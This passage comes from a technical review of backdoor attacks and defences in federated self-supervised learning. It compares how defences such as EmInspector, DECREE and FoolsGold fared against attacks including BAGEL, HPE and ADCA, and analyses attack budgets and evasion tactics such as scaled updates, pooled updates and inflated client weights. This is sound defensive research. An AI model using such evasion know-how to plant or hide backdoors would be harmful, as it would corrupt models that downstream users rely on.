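The premise that clean encoders agree with public reference encoders is less likely to hold for an encoder from FSSL, because agreement grows with encoder size and training data, and FSSL experiments often train a ResNet-18 on small photographs. A user who trusts DINOv2 could also use its embeddings directly instead of the federated encoder's. The federated encoder is most valuable for private images unlike those on the public web, such as medical scans, but the public references may be least reliable on those images.

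### Who could run these defences in a federation

The table compares what each defence requires with what the parties in FSSL have.

| Defence | What it must see | Assumption about the trigger | Who could run it in FSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A downstream classifier and clean images for its task | Small pattern | Downstream user whose task includes the target class |
| DECREE | The encoder's parameters and some unlabelled images | Small patch that makes embeddings nearly identical | Server or downstream user |
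| PatchSearch, PoisonCAM | All training images, and control of retraining | Patch smaller than the object in the picture | Each client, on its own images only |
| DIFT | Embeddings of all training images during training, and ten clean images per class | Triggered embeddings are dense and far from clean ones | Nobody, without changes |
| Saha and colleagues' distillation | The encoder and thousands of clean images | None, if the clean images lack the trigger | Server or user with enough images |
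| Beatrix | Internal features and clean images sorted by class | Unusual feature correlations | Downstream user |
| Platonic defence | Embeddings, trusted encoders and clean images | Triggered embeddings disagree with the references | Downstream user |

A federated test of PatchSearch can be hard to interpret. Clients in the EmInspector experiments held 2,000 images each, so if each client searched its own data, the standard 1,000 clusters would contain two images on average and the settings would need to change. An honest client might still find images that an attacker had planted on a website. A malicious client might find nothing even if it ran the search, because the attackers in those experiments could add the trigger to images while computing their loss, without storing the altered images.

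An experimenter can avoid these problems by pooling all the clients' images and searching them together, but no party in a real federation could do this. A low ASR from such a test would therefore overstate the protection available. A high ASR would be ambiguous, since the search may have failed only because there were no stored triggers to find. The test report has to state who ran PatchSearch, on which images, and whether the clients then trained a new encoder.

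DIFT has a similar problem. Clients could send the server their embeddings after each round, but a malicious client could send embeddings of clean images. The server would also need ten examples of every class, but the classes that matter may not be known until someone builds a downstream classifier.

DECREE fits FSSL best of the defences that act before an encoder is released. The server can scan the averaged encoder even if privacy rules prevent it from seeing individual clients' models. Scanning each client's encoder would also show which clients to exclude, but would take longer and risk more false alarms. A backdoor still forming over many rounds may have an ASR well below the 99% for which Feng and colleagues designed DECREE, so a clean result early in training is weak evidence that the final encoder is clean.

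## Tests run by the designers of new attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack on FSSL usually test it against existing defences. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the earliest of these tests in *BAGEL*, and the designers of BADFSS, IPBA, HPE and ADCA published theirs between 2024 and February 2026. Huang and colleagues call their study the first on backdoors in FSSL, and it predates the two 2024 papers that make the same claim.

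The BAGEL attack targets several downstream tasks at once. BADFSS adds a loss that uses labels the attacker gave to its own images. IPBA replaces the visible patch with a faint, trained alteration of the whole image. HPE adds synthetic examples to the malicious client's training. ADCA splits the trigger among several clients, which pool their updates between rounds.

The table gives the default settings, with those of EmInspector's original test for comparison. BAGEL used a ResNet-50 and the others a ResNet-18.

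| Test | Training method | Clients per round | Malicious clients | Rounds | Local epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | SimCLR | 10 | 3 in every attack round | Attack follows 200 honest rounds | 1 honest, 10 malicious |
| BADFSS | MoCo v2 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| IPBA | SimCLR | 5 | 1 | 200 | 3 |
| HPE | MoCo v2 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 3 |
| ADCA | SimCLR | 10 of 25 | 5 of the 25 | 25 | 3 |
| EmInspector's original test | SimCLR | 10 of 25 | 5 of the 25 | 30, on a nearly trained encoder | 10 |

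### Two defences that stopped some attacks

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of BAGEL. In the centralised version, all three malicious clients pursue the same three targets: the digit one in SVHN, trucks in CIFAR-10 and yield signs in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. In the decentralised version, each client pursues one of the three. With evenly distributed data and no defence, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 93.3% for the centralised attack and 96.1% for the decentralised one, compared with 11.6% without an attack.

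The attack's designers then tried FoolsGold and Clip & Noise, a defence that shortens updates above a certain length and adds random noise. The attackers either took part in every round or sent a single update, multiplied by 100, once in a hundred rounds.

| Attack | ASR with FoolsGold | ASR with Clip & Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Every round, same targets | Stays low | High |
| Every round, separate targets | Rises slowly, then high | High |
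| One enlarged update, same targets | Lower than with separate targets | Low |
| One enlarged update, separate targets | Higher than with the same targets | Low |

Huang and colleagues published these results only as graphs and did not report clean accuracy for them. Clipping succeeded against enlarged updates because it limits how far each update can move the encoder. When the server averages updates from ten clients, an update multiplied by 100 moves the encoder by ten times the update's original length. If the server first clips the update to its original length, it moves the encoder by only a tenth of that length.

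FoolsGold's success is more surprising, because Qian and colleagues later measured an ASR of 100% against it on CIFAR-10. Both attacks build on BadEncoder's losses, and neither study trained an output layer, so the missing output layer cannot fully explain why FoolsGold failed in the later test.

Participation may matter more, because FoolsGold scores clients on their accumulated updates. In the BAGEL test, the same three malicious clients took part in every attack round and trained for ten epochs each time, while honest clients trained for one. This would give the attackers long and similar histories. In Qian and colleagues' test, the server drew clients at random, so each malicious client took part in about 12 of the 30 attack rounds. Neither study varied participation on its own.

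In Huang and colleagues' test, each defence worked in at least one condition, which shows that the researchers' version of it functioned. Most of the later tests lack this evidence. When a defence fails in every condition, the attack may be too strong, or the experimenters may have set up the defence badly.

### Scanning encoders and inspecting images

Zhang and colleagues tested BADFSS only against Neural Cleanse and DECREE. The server scanned each encoder it received and left any it flagged out of that round. Without a defence, BADFSS had an ASR of 96.1% and a clean accuracy of 80.5% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues plot the effect of the scans, describe it as limited, and conclude that existing defences are insufficient. They tried none of the defences that compare clients' updates, so their experiment supports that conclusion only for the two defences they tested.

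The server in this test held between 1% and 15% of the training set, or 500 to 7,500 images for CIFAR-10. A real server could not normally collect that many of the clients' images, so this favoured the defender. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the scanners flagged honest encoders, or whether the scanners would have flagged an older attack in the same set-up.

Neither Neural Cleanse nor DECREE detected IPBA in the IPBA test. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 0.98 and 1.37, below its detection threshold of 2. DECREE raises an alarm when the smallest mask it finds measures less than 0.1, and here the smallest masks measured between 0.19 and 0.37. These failures were predictable because IPBA alters the whole image. HPE uses a small patch, so it is a fairer test of DECREE, but Wang and colleagues report that result only as a plot.

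HPE's designers list Grad-CAM among the defences that their attack resists, but their evidence hardly supports this. They write that for triggered images the map focuses clearly on the trigger, which is what a defender would hope to see. In the IPBA test, by contrast, the maps of the clean and backdoored models looked much alike.

Wang and colleagues did include an older attack, BadEncoder, as a control when they tested Beatrix. Beatrix clearly separated BadEncoder's triggered images from clean ones, while HPE's triggered images partly overlapped with the clean ones. This shows that Beatrix worked and that HPE was harder for it to detect. But Beatrix might still detect many of HPE's triggered images despite the partial overlap, and Wang and colleagues give no detection rate.

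### Defences that the server uses while averaging

The IPBA, HPE and ADCA papers also give numerical results for defences in the federation itself. The table shows the ASR, then the clean accuracy, for the encoders labelled CIFAR-10.

| Defence | IPBA | HPE | ADCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from the main results) | 96.11% / 72.82% | 99.41% / 77.36% | 96.57% / 75.24% |
| Krum | 95.67% / 72.37% | 95.29% / 78.13% | – |
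| Trimmed mean | 90.45% / 74.12% | – | – |
| FLTrust | – | 98.29% / 77.25% | 93.14% / 65.26% |
| FoolsGold | 92.23% / 69.61% | 92.28% / 75.42% | – |
| FLAME | 94.46% / 70.23% | 96.81% / 76.73% | 92.76% / 66.45% |
| FLARE | 93.29% / 71.52% | 96.68% / 77.08% | – |
| PatchSearch | – | – | 90.45% / 63.72% |
| PoisonCAM | – | – | 89.73% / 64.43% |
| EmInspector | 95.47% / 72.13% | 94.37% / 75.16% | 51.36% / 67.73% |

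On STL-10, the ASR was between 96.9% and 99.7% for IPBA and between 92.2% and 95.6% for HPE, whichever defence the server used. For ADCA, the ASR with EmInspector was 50.4% on STL-10 and 45.4% on CIFAR-100. With the other four defences, it was above 90% on STL-10 and above 85% on CIFAR-100.

None of the three defence tables has a row without a defence, so the first row here comes from the main results. It may not be an exact match, because in all three papers the main results labelled "CIFAR-10" are for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, and the defence tables do not name the classifier's task.

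This matters most for ADCA. Wang and colleagues write that most of the defences lower accuracy slightly, but accuracy with the five defences was between 7.5 and 11.5 percentage points below the 75.24% in the first row. With very uneven data, the undefended encoder's accuracy was 66.46%, almost the same as with FLAME. The defence test may therefore have used uneven data. If so, the undefended ASR to compare against would be 91.37%, and FLAME and FLTrust would have had no visible benefit.

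In HPE's tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changes with any of the six defences. On STL-10, it is between 9 and 11 points below the main result with all six, which suggests that some other setting changed too. Accuracy with Krum is 78.13%, slightly above the 77.23% of an unattacked encoder, although discarding all updates but one should lower accuracy somewhat. Variation between runs could explain a gap of this size, but each setting has only one figure, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged ten runs of each experiment.

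Some of the failures were certain given the test set-up. FoolsGold cannot catch a lone attacker, and the standard set-ups for IPBA and HPE contain only one malicious client. An ASR of 92% against FoolsGold in those tests therefore adds nothing to what could be predicted from FoolsGold's formula.

For the remaining defences, settings could matter, but the three papers report none of them, including the number of attackers set for Krum, the noise level for FLAME, and the number of server images for FLTrust or EmInspector. The ADCA paper also does not explain who ran PatchSearch and PoisonCAM or on whose images. It describes PoisonCAM as resetting suspicious channels inside the network, but the published PoisonCAM deletes poisoned training images. If Wang and colleagues ran what they describe, they tested a different defence.

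### Four incompatible results for EmInspector

With EmInspector in place, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 13% to 18% in the original test by Qian and colleagues, 51.4% in the ADCA test, 94.4% in the HPE test and 95.5% in the IPBA test.

The HPE paper uses the name "EmInspector" for both an attack and a defence, which can mislead readers. In its comparison of attacks, the name refers to the attack that Qian and colleagues studied, which had an ASR of 95.75% without a defence. In its defence table, the name refers to the defence, against which HPE had an ASR of 94.37%. Only the 94.37% figure measures how well EmInspector protects an encoder.

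Of the explanations for the gap, the training method is the easiest to discount. HPE used MoCo v2 and Qian and colleagues used SimCLR, but Wang and colleagues also used SimCLR for IPBA, and EmInspector did no better there. With EmInspector, the ASR was within a percentage point of the ASR with no defence.

The number of clients is harder to rule out as an explanation. Both results near 95% come from federations of five clients with one attacker, and both lower results come from federations of 25. Having only one attacker cannot fully explain the difference, because EmInspector detected attackers who were alone in a round of its original tests, although each was one of ten clients rather than five. The ADCA result also shows that EmInspector can fail with 25 clients.

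Honest clients' training also differed between the tests. EmInspector depends on honest encoders drifting apart, and clients trained for ten epochs per round in its original test but three in the other tests. Epochs are a poor measure of how much a client trains, however, because each client in a five-client federation holds more images. If five clients split CIFAR-10 equally, each processes 30,000 images in three epochs, more than the 20,000 each client processed in ten epochs in the original test.

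The optimiser may have mattered more. Qian and colleagues' honest clients used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. The IPBA and HPE tests used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same rate, which usually changes a network much less per step than Adam does. Honest encoders may have stayed so close to the global encoder that a malicious one no longer stood out for being close to it. The researchers could check this by measuring how far honest embeddings moved in each round.

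More rounds alone could not have defeated EmInspector. If the server removed every malicious client in every round, the ASR would stay at its starting level whether training ran for 30 rounds or 200. Extra rounds matter only if the server misses some malicious clients, which then have more time to establish the backdoor. In the ADCA test, EmInspector partially failed within 25 rounds.

The remaining explanation, that the newer attacks are better, is less convincing than it seems for IPBA. Its malicious clients train their encoder with the same two losses as Qian and colleagues' attackers, apart from one sign that is probably a misprint. IPBA's main new feature is its trigger, but EmInspector examines embeddings of clean images, so a new trigger can affect it only indirectly. IPBA also poisons a smaller share of the attacker's images, which could matter. But the client set-up, the optimiser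 or the researchers' implementation of EmInspector could each explain the result just as well as the new trigger.

HPE changes the attacker's loss function, so a better attack is a more plausible explanation for its result. ADCA's test is the closest match to the original. It uses the same training method, network and number of clients, nearly the same losses, and a trigger split among attackers. The main known differences are that ADCA's attackers pool their updates and that all clients train for fewer epochs. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of pooling without a defence, but not with EmInspector running.

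Wang and colleagues could have resolved much of this with one more run. They had already tested Qian and colleagues' attack in HPE's five-client set-up, where it reached an ASR of 95.75%, and could have repeated that test with EmInspector switched on. An ASR near 15% would have shown that their version of the defence worked with five clients and that HPE is harder to stop. An ASR near 95% would have suggested that the defence failed because of the set-up or the implementation. They had also run HPE without a defence, with ten of 25 clients per round and one attacker among the ten, and measured an ASR of 94.3%. Adding EmInspector to that run would have tested whether the number of clients matters.

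### Partial protection is not failure

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are "ineffective" against ADCA. This fairly describes four of the five they tried. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 89.7% and 93.1% with FLAME, FLTrust, PatchSearch and PoisonCAM, but 51.4% with EmInspector.

EmInspector cancelled about half of the attack's effect, though the exact share depends on which undefended runs are the right comparison. If they are the runs with evenly distributed data, where the ASR was 96.6% under attack and 10.6% without one, EmInspector removed 45 of the 86 percentage points that the attack had added. If they are the runs with the most uneven data, it removed 40 of 89. EmInspector also had the highest clean accuracy of the five defences on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

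A classifier that gives the attacker's label to half of all triggered images still has a working backdoor, so this result is not good enough for anyone who has to rely on the encoder. An attacker who can submit several images will soon succeed. People would have reason to abandon EmInspector if it were simply ineffective, but this result is a reason to improve it.

How best to improve it depends on why the ASR ended near 50%. The server may have caught some malicious clients in every round, or all of them in some rounds and none in others. Without a defence, halving the share of malicious clients cut the ASR of Qian and colleagues' shared-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 to 56.5%. A defence that caught about half of ADCA's malicious updates might therefore produce an ASR of about 51%, although the attacks differ. The ADCA paper doesn't report which clients the server dropped in each round, so readers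 can't check whether this happened.

### What attack designers have reason to check

A single successful attack can refute a general claim. If HPE reaches an ASR of 94% against a correctly implemented EmInspector, then EmInspector does not stop backdoors in FSSL in general, however many other attacks it stops. This holds regardless of who ran the experiment or whether the attack is typical. Attack papers are most useful for refuting such claims, because designers of defences seldom look hard for attacks that defeat their own methods.

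The argument holds only if the defences are correctly implemented, and attack designers have little reason to make sure of that. A new attack is easier to publish if it defeats every defence it is tested against. Designers therefore don't need to look for a mistake or a better setting when a defence fails on the first try, but they have good reason to recheck the test or revise the attack when it succeeds. They also know which rule the server uses, which the attacker in their papers' scenarios does not, and they can keep adjusting the attack after seeing how each defence responds, while the defence stays the same.

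The same incentive applies to rival attacks. In the HPE comparison, BadEncoder had an ASR of 64.3%, while the attack by Qian and colleagues, which uses BadEncoder's losses, had 95.8% with the same encoder and downstream task. A 31.5-point gap between such closely related attacks suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the ideas being compared.

Results that go against a designer's interest deserve more trust. Huang and colleagues reported that FoolsGold limited one version of their attack, and Wang and colleagues reported the 51.4% figure for ADCA even though it weakens their conclusion.

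The three unfavourable results for EmInspector are also less independent than they look. Jiayao Wang is the first author of the IPBA, HPE and ADCA papers, and four other researchers appear on all three. One of them, Jiale Zhang, is the first author of *BADFSS*. If the group used the same EmInspector code for all three papers, a single mistake in it could affect all three results. Qian and colleagues have released their code, but none of the three papers states whether the group used it. The papers also don't cite any repeat of EmInspector's test by researchers who had designed neither the defence nor a competing attack, though one may exist.

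Some of the printed baselines need checking too. The HPE paper reports an ASR before any attack of 11.72% on ImageNet-100 with mildly uneven data and 5.28% with strongly uneven data. The IPBA paper reports the same two figures for a different dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, and a different training method. HPE's baselines for CIFAR-10, 10.70% and 4.79%, also match two that Qian and colleagues had published for different conditions. Four matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be chance, and copying errors may explain them. These baselines do not affect the ASR figures measured with defences in place, but the raw results would help show how reliable the tables are.

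The evidence against Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and FLARE is stronger, because Qian and colleagues and Wang's group both found that these defences fail. But both groups had an interest in that result, since a new defence or a new attack looks better when older defences fail. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than their disagreement about EmInspector makes it seem. Among the groups that reported results for transferred defences, only Huang and colleagues found one that worked, and they tested it against attackers it was designed to catch.

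## Making attack budgets equal

All four tests of EmInspector had 20% malicious clients, but the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 ranged from 13% to 95%. An equal share of malicious clients does not by itself make attackers equally strong, because an attack budget also includes the number and timing of rounds, the poisoned images, the amount and speed of local training, the size of the updates, cooperation between malicious clients, and knowledge of the system. A defence may stop an attacker with a small budget and fail against one with a large budget, so two results can be compared only if the attackers had similar budgets.

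The table breaks down three of the four budgets, using the default settings.

| Part of the budget | EmInspector's original test | HPE | ADCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of all clients | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Malicious clients per round | 2 on average | 1 | Slightly more than 2 on average |
| Malicious updates in the whole test | About 60 | 100 | Just over 50 |
| Poisoned images per malicious client | 2,000 | 100, if clients share CIFAR-10 equally | Not reported |
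| Epochs of poisoned training per round | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate of the attack | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Limit on changes to the encoder | Loss term for clean images | Maximum distance from the global encoder; only rarely updated parameters change | Loss term for clean images |
| Cooperation | Same reference image; same trigger or pieces of one | None | Pieces of one trigger; pooled updates |

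The effect of a given number of attack rounds depends heavily on when they occur. Qian and colleagues first trained the CIFAR-10 encoder for 400 rounds without an attack. When the attackers started in round 5 instead, they still implanted the backdoor, but the ASR rose much more slowly. An attacker therefore gains more from thirty rounds at the end of training than from thirty at the beginning.

### How many attackers attend each round

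Suppose that five of 25 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The probability that a round contains *k* malicious clients is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{5}{k}\binom{20}{10-k}}{\binom{25}{10}}$$

| Malicious clients in the round | Probability | Expected number of rounds out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 25.7% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 38.5% | 11.6 |
| 3 | 23.7% | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 1.8 |
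| 5 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

The average is two attackers per round, but most rounds have more or fewer. This matters for any defence set up for a fixed number of attackers. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end faces more than two attackers in 30.1% of rounds, but never does if exactly two take part every time. Krum, set for three attackers, faces more than three in 6.4% of rounds, and no other setting would help in those rounds, because Krum's guarantee allows at most three attackers among ten clients. The same 20% share can therefore stay within a defence's limits throughout the test or exceed them every few rounds, depending on whether the number of attackers per round is fixed or varies.

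It is unclear which of these situations applied in EmInspector's original test. Qian and colleagues write that the server picked ten of the 25 clients at random, which implies varying attendance, but their detection figures suggest that exactly two attackers attended each round when 20% of clients were malicious. At that setting, EmInspector wrongly dropped 1.25%, 5%, 7.5% or 8.75% of honest clients, depending on the attack's settings. All four figures are multiples of 1/80, as they would be if the researchers had counted eight honest clients in each of ten rounds. The malicious clients' average scores also fit this pattern. Every individual score is an even number, so an average over two malicious clients in each of ten rounds must be a multiple of 0.1, and all five averages are. The tests with 10% and 30% malicious clients also suggest that the percentages applied to the ten clients in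 each round, since 10% and 30% of 25 clients would be 2.5 and 7.5 clients.

This is only an inference. Random draws would also produce exactly 20 malicious appearances in ten rounds about one time in eight. At a 30% share, EmInspector wrongly dropped 2.83% of honest clients, which does not quite match the 2.86% that two out of 70 would give. The detection figures may also come from different runs than the ASR comparison. Attendance may not have changed the result for trimmed mean, since stealthy updates can survive trimming anyway, but it does determine whether the operator's setting was fair.

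In other tests, the researchers openly controlled how many malicious clients took part in each round. Wang and colleagues tested HPE with ten of 25 clients per round and guaranteed that exactly one of the ten was malicious. If it was the only malicious client among the 25, a random draw would have picked it in 40% of rounds, so the guarantee made it take part 2.5 times as often. For ADCA, Wang and colleagues let the number of attackers vary but guaranteed at least one per round. They also tested ADCA with 20 of 80 clients per round to see whether the number of clients matters. Ten of the 80 were malicious, so the malicious share also fell, from 20% to 12.5%. The undefended ASR on CIFAR-10 fell by less than two percentage points, and the test cannot separate the effect of more clients from that of a smaller malicious share.

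Random attendance is the better default because it matches how a server picks clients. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in labelled federated learning, uses it for its main tests, with an attacker who controls 10% of all clients. It also includes a test in which all malicious clients attack together in a single round. Researchers can still use fixed attendance when they need it, for instance to compare two defences with little random variation, as long as they report it.

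### Counting poisoned images

Another way to measure a budget is to count how often malicious clients train on a poisoned image. The count is the number of malicious updates times the poisoned epochs per update times the poisoned images per client. For EmInspector's original test and for HPE, this gives

$$\underbrace{2\times 30}_{\text{updates}}\times \underbrace{9}_{\text{epochs}}\times \underbrace{2{,}000}_{\text{images}} = 1{,}080{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{1\times 100}_{\text{updates}}\times \underbrace{3}_{\text{epochs}}\times \underbrace{100}_{\text{images}} = 30{,}000$$

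By this measure, the attackers in EmInspector's test spent 36 times as much, although both tests had the same malicious share.

The first figure assumes that an average of two malicious clients took part, put the trigger on all their images, and trained honestly for one epoch out of ten. The second assumes that five clients split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally and that the reported 1% poisoning rate applies to the malicious client's own 10,000 images. If it applies to the whole training set, the attacker had 500 poisoned images and the second figure rises to 150,000, which is still only about a seventh of the first.

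EmInspector stopped the attackers who poisoned more images and failed against the one who poisoned fewer, so a larger poisoning budget cannot explain its failure, but a smaller one might. Heavy training on triggered images may bunch malicious embeddings together, which would help EmInspector, while poisoning only 1% of images may leave weaker traces. Running HPE with all of its images poisoned, and the older attack with 1%, would test this.

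The count treats every training step as equal, but the learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and it was 50 times higher in EmInspector's test. If that test used batches of 128 images, as the HPE test did, a malicious client with 2,000 images would take 144 poisoned steps per round. HPE's malicious client would take 237 steps, most of them on clean images. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 7.2 for EmInspector and 0.24 for HPE. With gradients of equal size and no momentum, the attackers in EmInspector's test could move the encoder about 30 times as far per round. But honest clients in the HPE test also trained at the lower rate, so the attacker had smaller honest updates to overcome.

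HPE also gets more from each poisoned image, because it generates artificial embeddings near the image's own and trains on them as additional matches. A count of poisoned images leaves these out. Wang and colleagues report that the attack remained strong when they poisoned only 0.2% of images. The count is most useful for comparing two runs of the same attack, or for showing that two tests with the same malicious share have very different attack budgets.

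### Update size, cooperation and knowledge

An attacker can enlarge its update to offset the dilution from averaging, as in one BAGEL test. In model replacement, a malicious client scales its update so that the new global model comes close to the client's own model.

Model replacement added little to HPE, whose ASR was already near its maximum. Wang and colleagues ran the attack with and without model replacement against six defences. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, model replacement changed the ASR by between −1.2 and +2.2 percentage points and reduced clean accuracy by between 0.5 and 3.2 points. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that scaling can noticeably reduce clean accuracy in labelled training, and they argue that a stealthy attacker should avoid it. In *CARVY-FL* (2026), by contrast, the main threat is a backdoor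 combined with model replacement. Whether the attack uses model replacement matters when researchers test clipping, because clipping helps only against enlarged updates.

An attacker can also gain influence less visibly, through the weight the server gives each client. Federated Averaging weights clients by the number of images they hold, and a server that cannot see the images must rely on the number each client reports. If nine honest clients report 2,000 images each and a malicious one reports 20,000, the malicious client's weight is 20,000/38,000, or 53%, instead of the 10% it would have under equal weights. A test should therefore state whether the server uses equal weights, caps the reported number or accepts it unchecked.

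Cooperation can matter as much as the number of clients. ADCA's attackers pool their updates and begin the next round from the result instead of from the global encoder, so that honest updates do not wash out the backdoor between rounds. In Wang and colleagues' table, the ASR falls from 96.3% to 69.6% without pooling and to 87.2% without the split trigger, but their text swaps the two lower figures. Pooling therefore adds either about 27 points or about 9. Even the smaller gain is large enough that a comparison between ADCA and an attack without pooling should report both with the same form of cooperation.

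Attackers can also cooperate by sharing data. In *BackFed*, each malicious client has its own dataset, while in some earlier attacks all the malicious clients trained on the same one. Clients that share a dataset will probably send more similar updates, which makes them easier for a defence such as FoolsGold to catch.

Attackers also differ in what they know and what they can change. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) calls data poisoners weak attackers and those who can also change the training algorithm median attackers. Neither type has extra information from the server or honest clients. Some attacks on labelled training assume access to honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because an attacker who waits for those updates before computing its own may miss the upload deadline. They raise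 the same objection to attacks that need a lot of extra computation.

### Matching inputs or matching success

When two attacks use different resources, researchers have to choose what to hold equal. They can give both attackers the same resources, such as clients, rounds and images. Or they can adjust the attacks until both reach the same ASR without a defence, and then switch the defence on.

Comparing attacks with equal inputs shows a server operator which one is the greater threat. Someone who controls a few dozen accounts will choose the attack that achieves the most with them, and weakening that attack to match another would hide its advantage. Researchers can also fix the inputs before they run any experiments, which leaves less room for choosing favourable settings afterwards.

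Some inputs are hard to equalise because they have no common unit. No obvious number of poisoned images equals one extra malicious client or the ability to pool updates. The same inputs may also suit one attack and severely weaken another. Qian and colleagues' attackers poison all of their images, whereas HPE is designed to work with few. Limiting both to 1% favours HPE, while allowing both 100% removes its main advantage. Wang and colleagues do not state how many images the older attack poisoned in the HPE comparison, so it is unclear which rule applied. With five clients, the number could be 100 (1%) or 10,000 (100%).

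To measure how much of an attack a defence removes, researchers can instead compare attacks that are equally successful without the defence. Researchers can't learn anything about a defence from an attack that fails on an unprotected server, as with the loss functions that Qian and colleagues tried against EmInspector. If one attack starts at an ASR of 60% and another at 99%, a final ASR of 20% is a drop of 40 points for the first and 79 for the second. Matching the starting ASRs avoids this problem and doesn't require converting between images, clients and rounds.

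But the attack success rate (ASR) is a poor measure of an attack's strength when it is near 100%. In Qian and colleagues' undefended tests on CIFAR-10, doubling the malicious share from 20% to 40% raised the ASR only from 96.89% to 99.98%, but it cut the share of triggered images on which the attack failed from 3.11% to 0.02%, a factor of about 150. Two attacks that both score 97% or more may therefore differ greatly in strength, and a defence that removes half of the malicious updates could stop one and hardly affect the other. The undefended ASRs for EmInspector's original test, IPBA, HPE and ADCA all lie between 96% and 99.5%, so the attacks look well matched even though their budgets differ.

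Whether two attacks appear equally strong can also depend on when researchers measure them. In the HPE experiments, the ASRs of HPE and Qian and colleagues' attack were less than four points apart when the malicious clients left. After another 100 rounds of honest training, HPE's ASR was still 96.1%, while the other attack's had dropped to 58.7%.

### Reporting a curve

Researchers can test a range of attack budgets, rather than just one, and plot the ASR at each, with and without the defence. Qian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results without a defence show how much testing only one budget can miss.

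| Malicious share | ASR, all clients use one trigger | ASR, each client uses a piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| 20% | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| 40% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The two attacks seem equally strong at a 20% share but differ greatly at 10%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives the share needed for an ASR of 50% as about 8.5% for the shared trigger and 14% for the split one. These estimates are rough because each point is a single run and the curves are steep between points.

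The same method can express how much protection a defence gives. Let *b*<sub>0</sub> be the budget that an attack needs for an ASR of 50% on an unprotected server and *b<sub>D</sub>* the budget it needs against defence *D*. The ratio

$$R=\frac{b_D}{b_0}$$

is the factor by which the defence raises the price of the attack. A defence that catches every second malicious update would have a ratio of about 2. EmInspector caught all malicious clients in its original test at shares of up to 40%, so its ratio against the shared trigger was at least 40/8.5, or 4.7. For HPE and ADCA, the ratio is unknown, because their designers tested each defence at only one budget. The ratio also has a practical meaning, since an operator who knows what a malicious client costs can turn it into money.

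Each curve can vary only one part of the budget, and the ratio may differ between parts. For example, a defence could make extra clients nearly useless to the attacker while leaving extra rounds just as effective. The share of malicious clients and the number of poisoned images are sensible parts to vary first, because tests in FSSL differ most visibly in those two. Running every defence at five levels takes five times as much computing time, but this is manageable with ResNet-18 and small photographs.

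Each point on the curve also needs a stable measurement. The ASR can swing from round to round, as it did on CIFAR-100 in EmInspector's original test, so the last round may be unusually high or low. Chen and colleagues propose averaging the ASR over the last tenth of all rounds and reporting its standard deviation. For an attack that lasts 30 rounds, the last tenth is only three rounds, too few to estimate the variation well, so repeated runs would help more.

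### How many clients a real attacker could control

Equal budgets make a comparison fair, but they can still be unrealistic. The main critique of the budgets usually tested comes from research on labelled training. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the share of malicious clients in earlier experiments, typically 20% to 50%, with what they considered possible in deployed systems. They put the practical limit at 0.1% for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01% for one who also controls the model update.

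Their argument rests on cost. To control an update, an attacker has to break into the device, which they estimate costs about $25 if the attacker buys a phone for the purpose. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations. Controlling 20% of them would take 200 million devices and cost $5 billion. Even 0.01% would take 100,000 devices and $2.5 million, before paying engineers to keep the malicious code working in each new version of the app. An attacker with such access could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

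The two limits are judgements drawn from surveys and discussions among specialists, and two of the four researchers worked at Google. But the limits would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds to make 20% plausible for an app of this size. The experiments in FSSL cannot represent shares as low as these limits, since one malicious client among 25 is already 4%. At a share of 0.01% and with ten clients per round, an attacker would take part in one round out of 1,000 on average. Over 30 rounds, this gives an average of 0.03 malicious updates, compared with about 60 in EmInspector's original test.

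Shejwalkar and colleagues' results do not show that FSSL is safe at those shares, because they studied untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. Even when the attacker controlled only 0.01% of clients, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. A backdoor is easier to plant, because honest clients do not train on triggered images, so their updates do not directly counteract it. *CARVY-FL* warns that a few malicious clients can be enough for a backdoor. However, Qian and colleagues' split-trigger attack had almost no effect even at a 10% share. It is not known how well their attacks would work at 1% or less over thousands of rounds.

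Attackers can sometimes add fake clients instead of compromising real ones. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, explain that the literature is split between studies that assume the attacker compromises less than 1% of real clients and studies that assume it adds fake clients until they make up more than 10% of the total. They compared the costs of the two approaches for a federation of 1,000 clients, assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the relevant app. An attacker who needs real clients must therefore buy a hundred hijacked devices, on average, to get each one, while a fake client can run on any hijacked device.

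The table shows their results for labelled training on CIFAR-10 with about 20% malicious clients. The server took the median of the updates for each parameter, and the attackers tried to lower accuracy. In the mixed attacks, a generative model trained on the compromised clients' images supplied data for the fake clients.

| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |
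| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49% |
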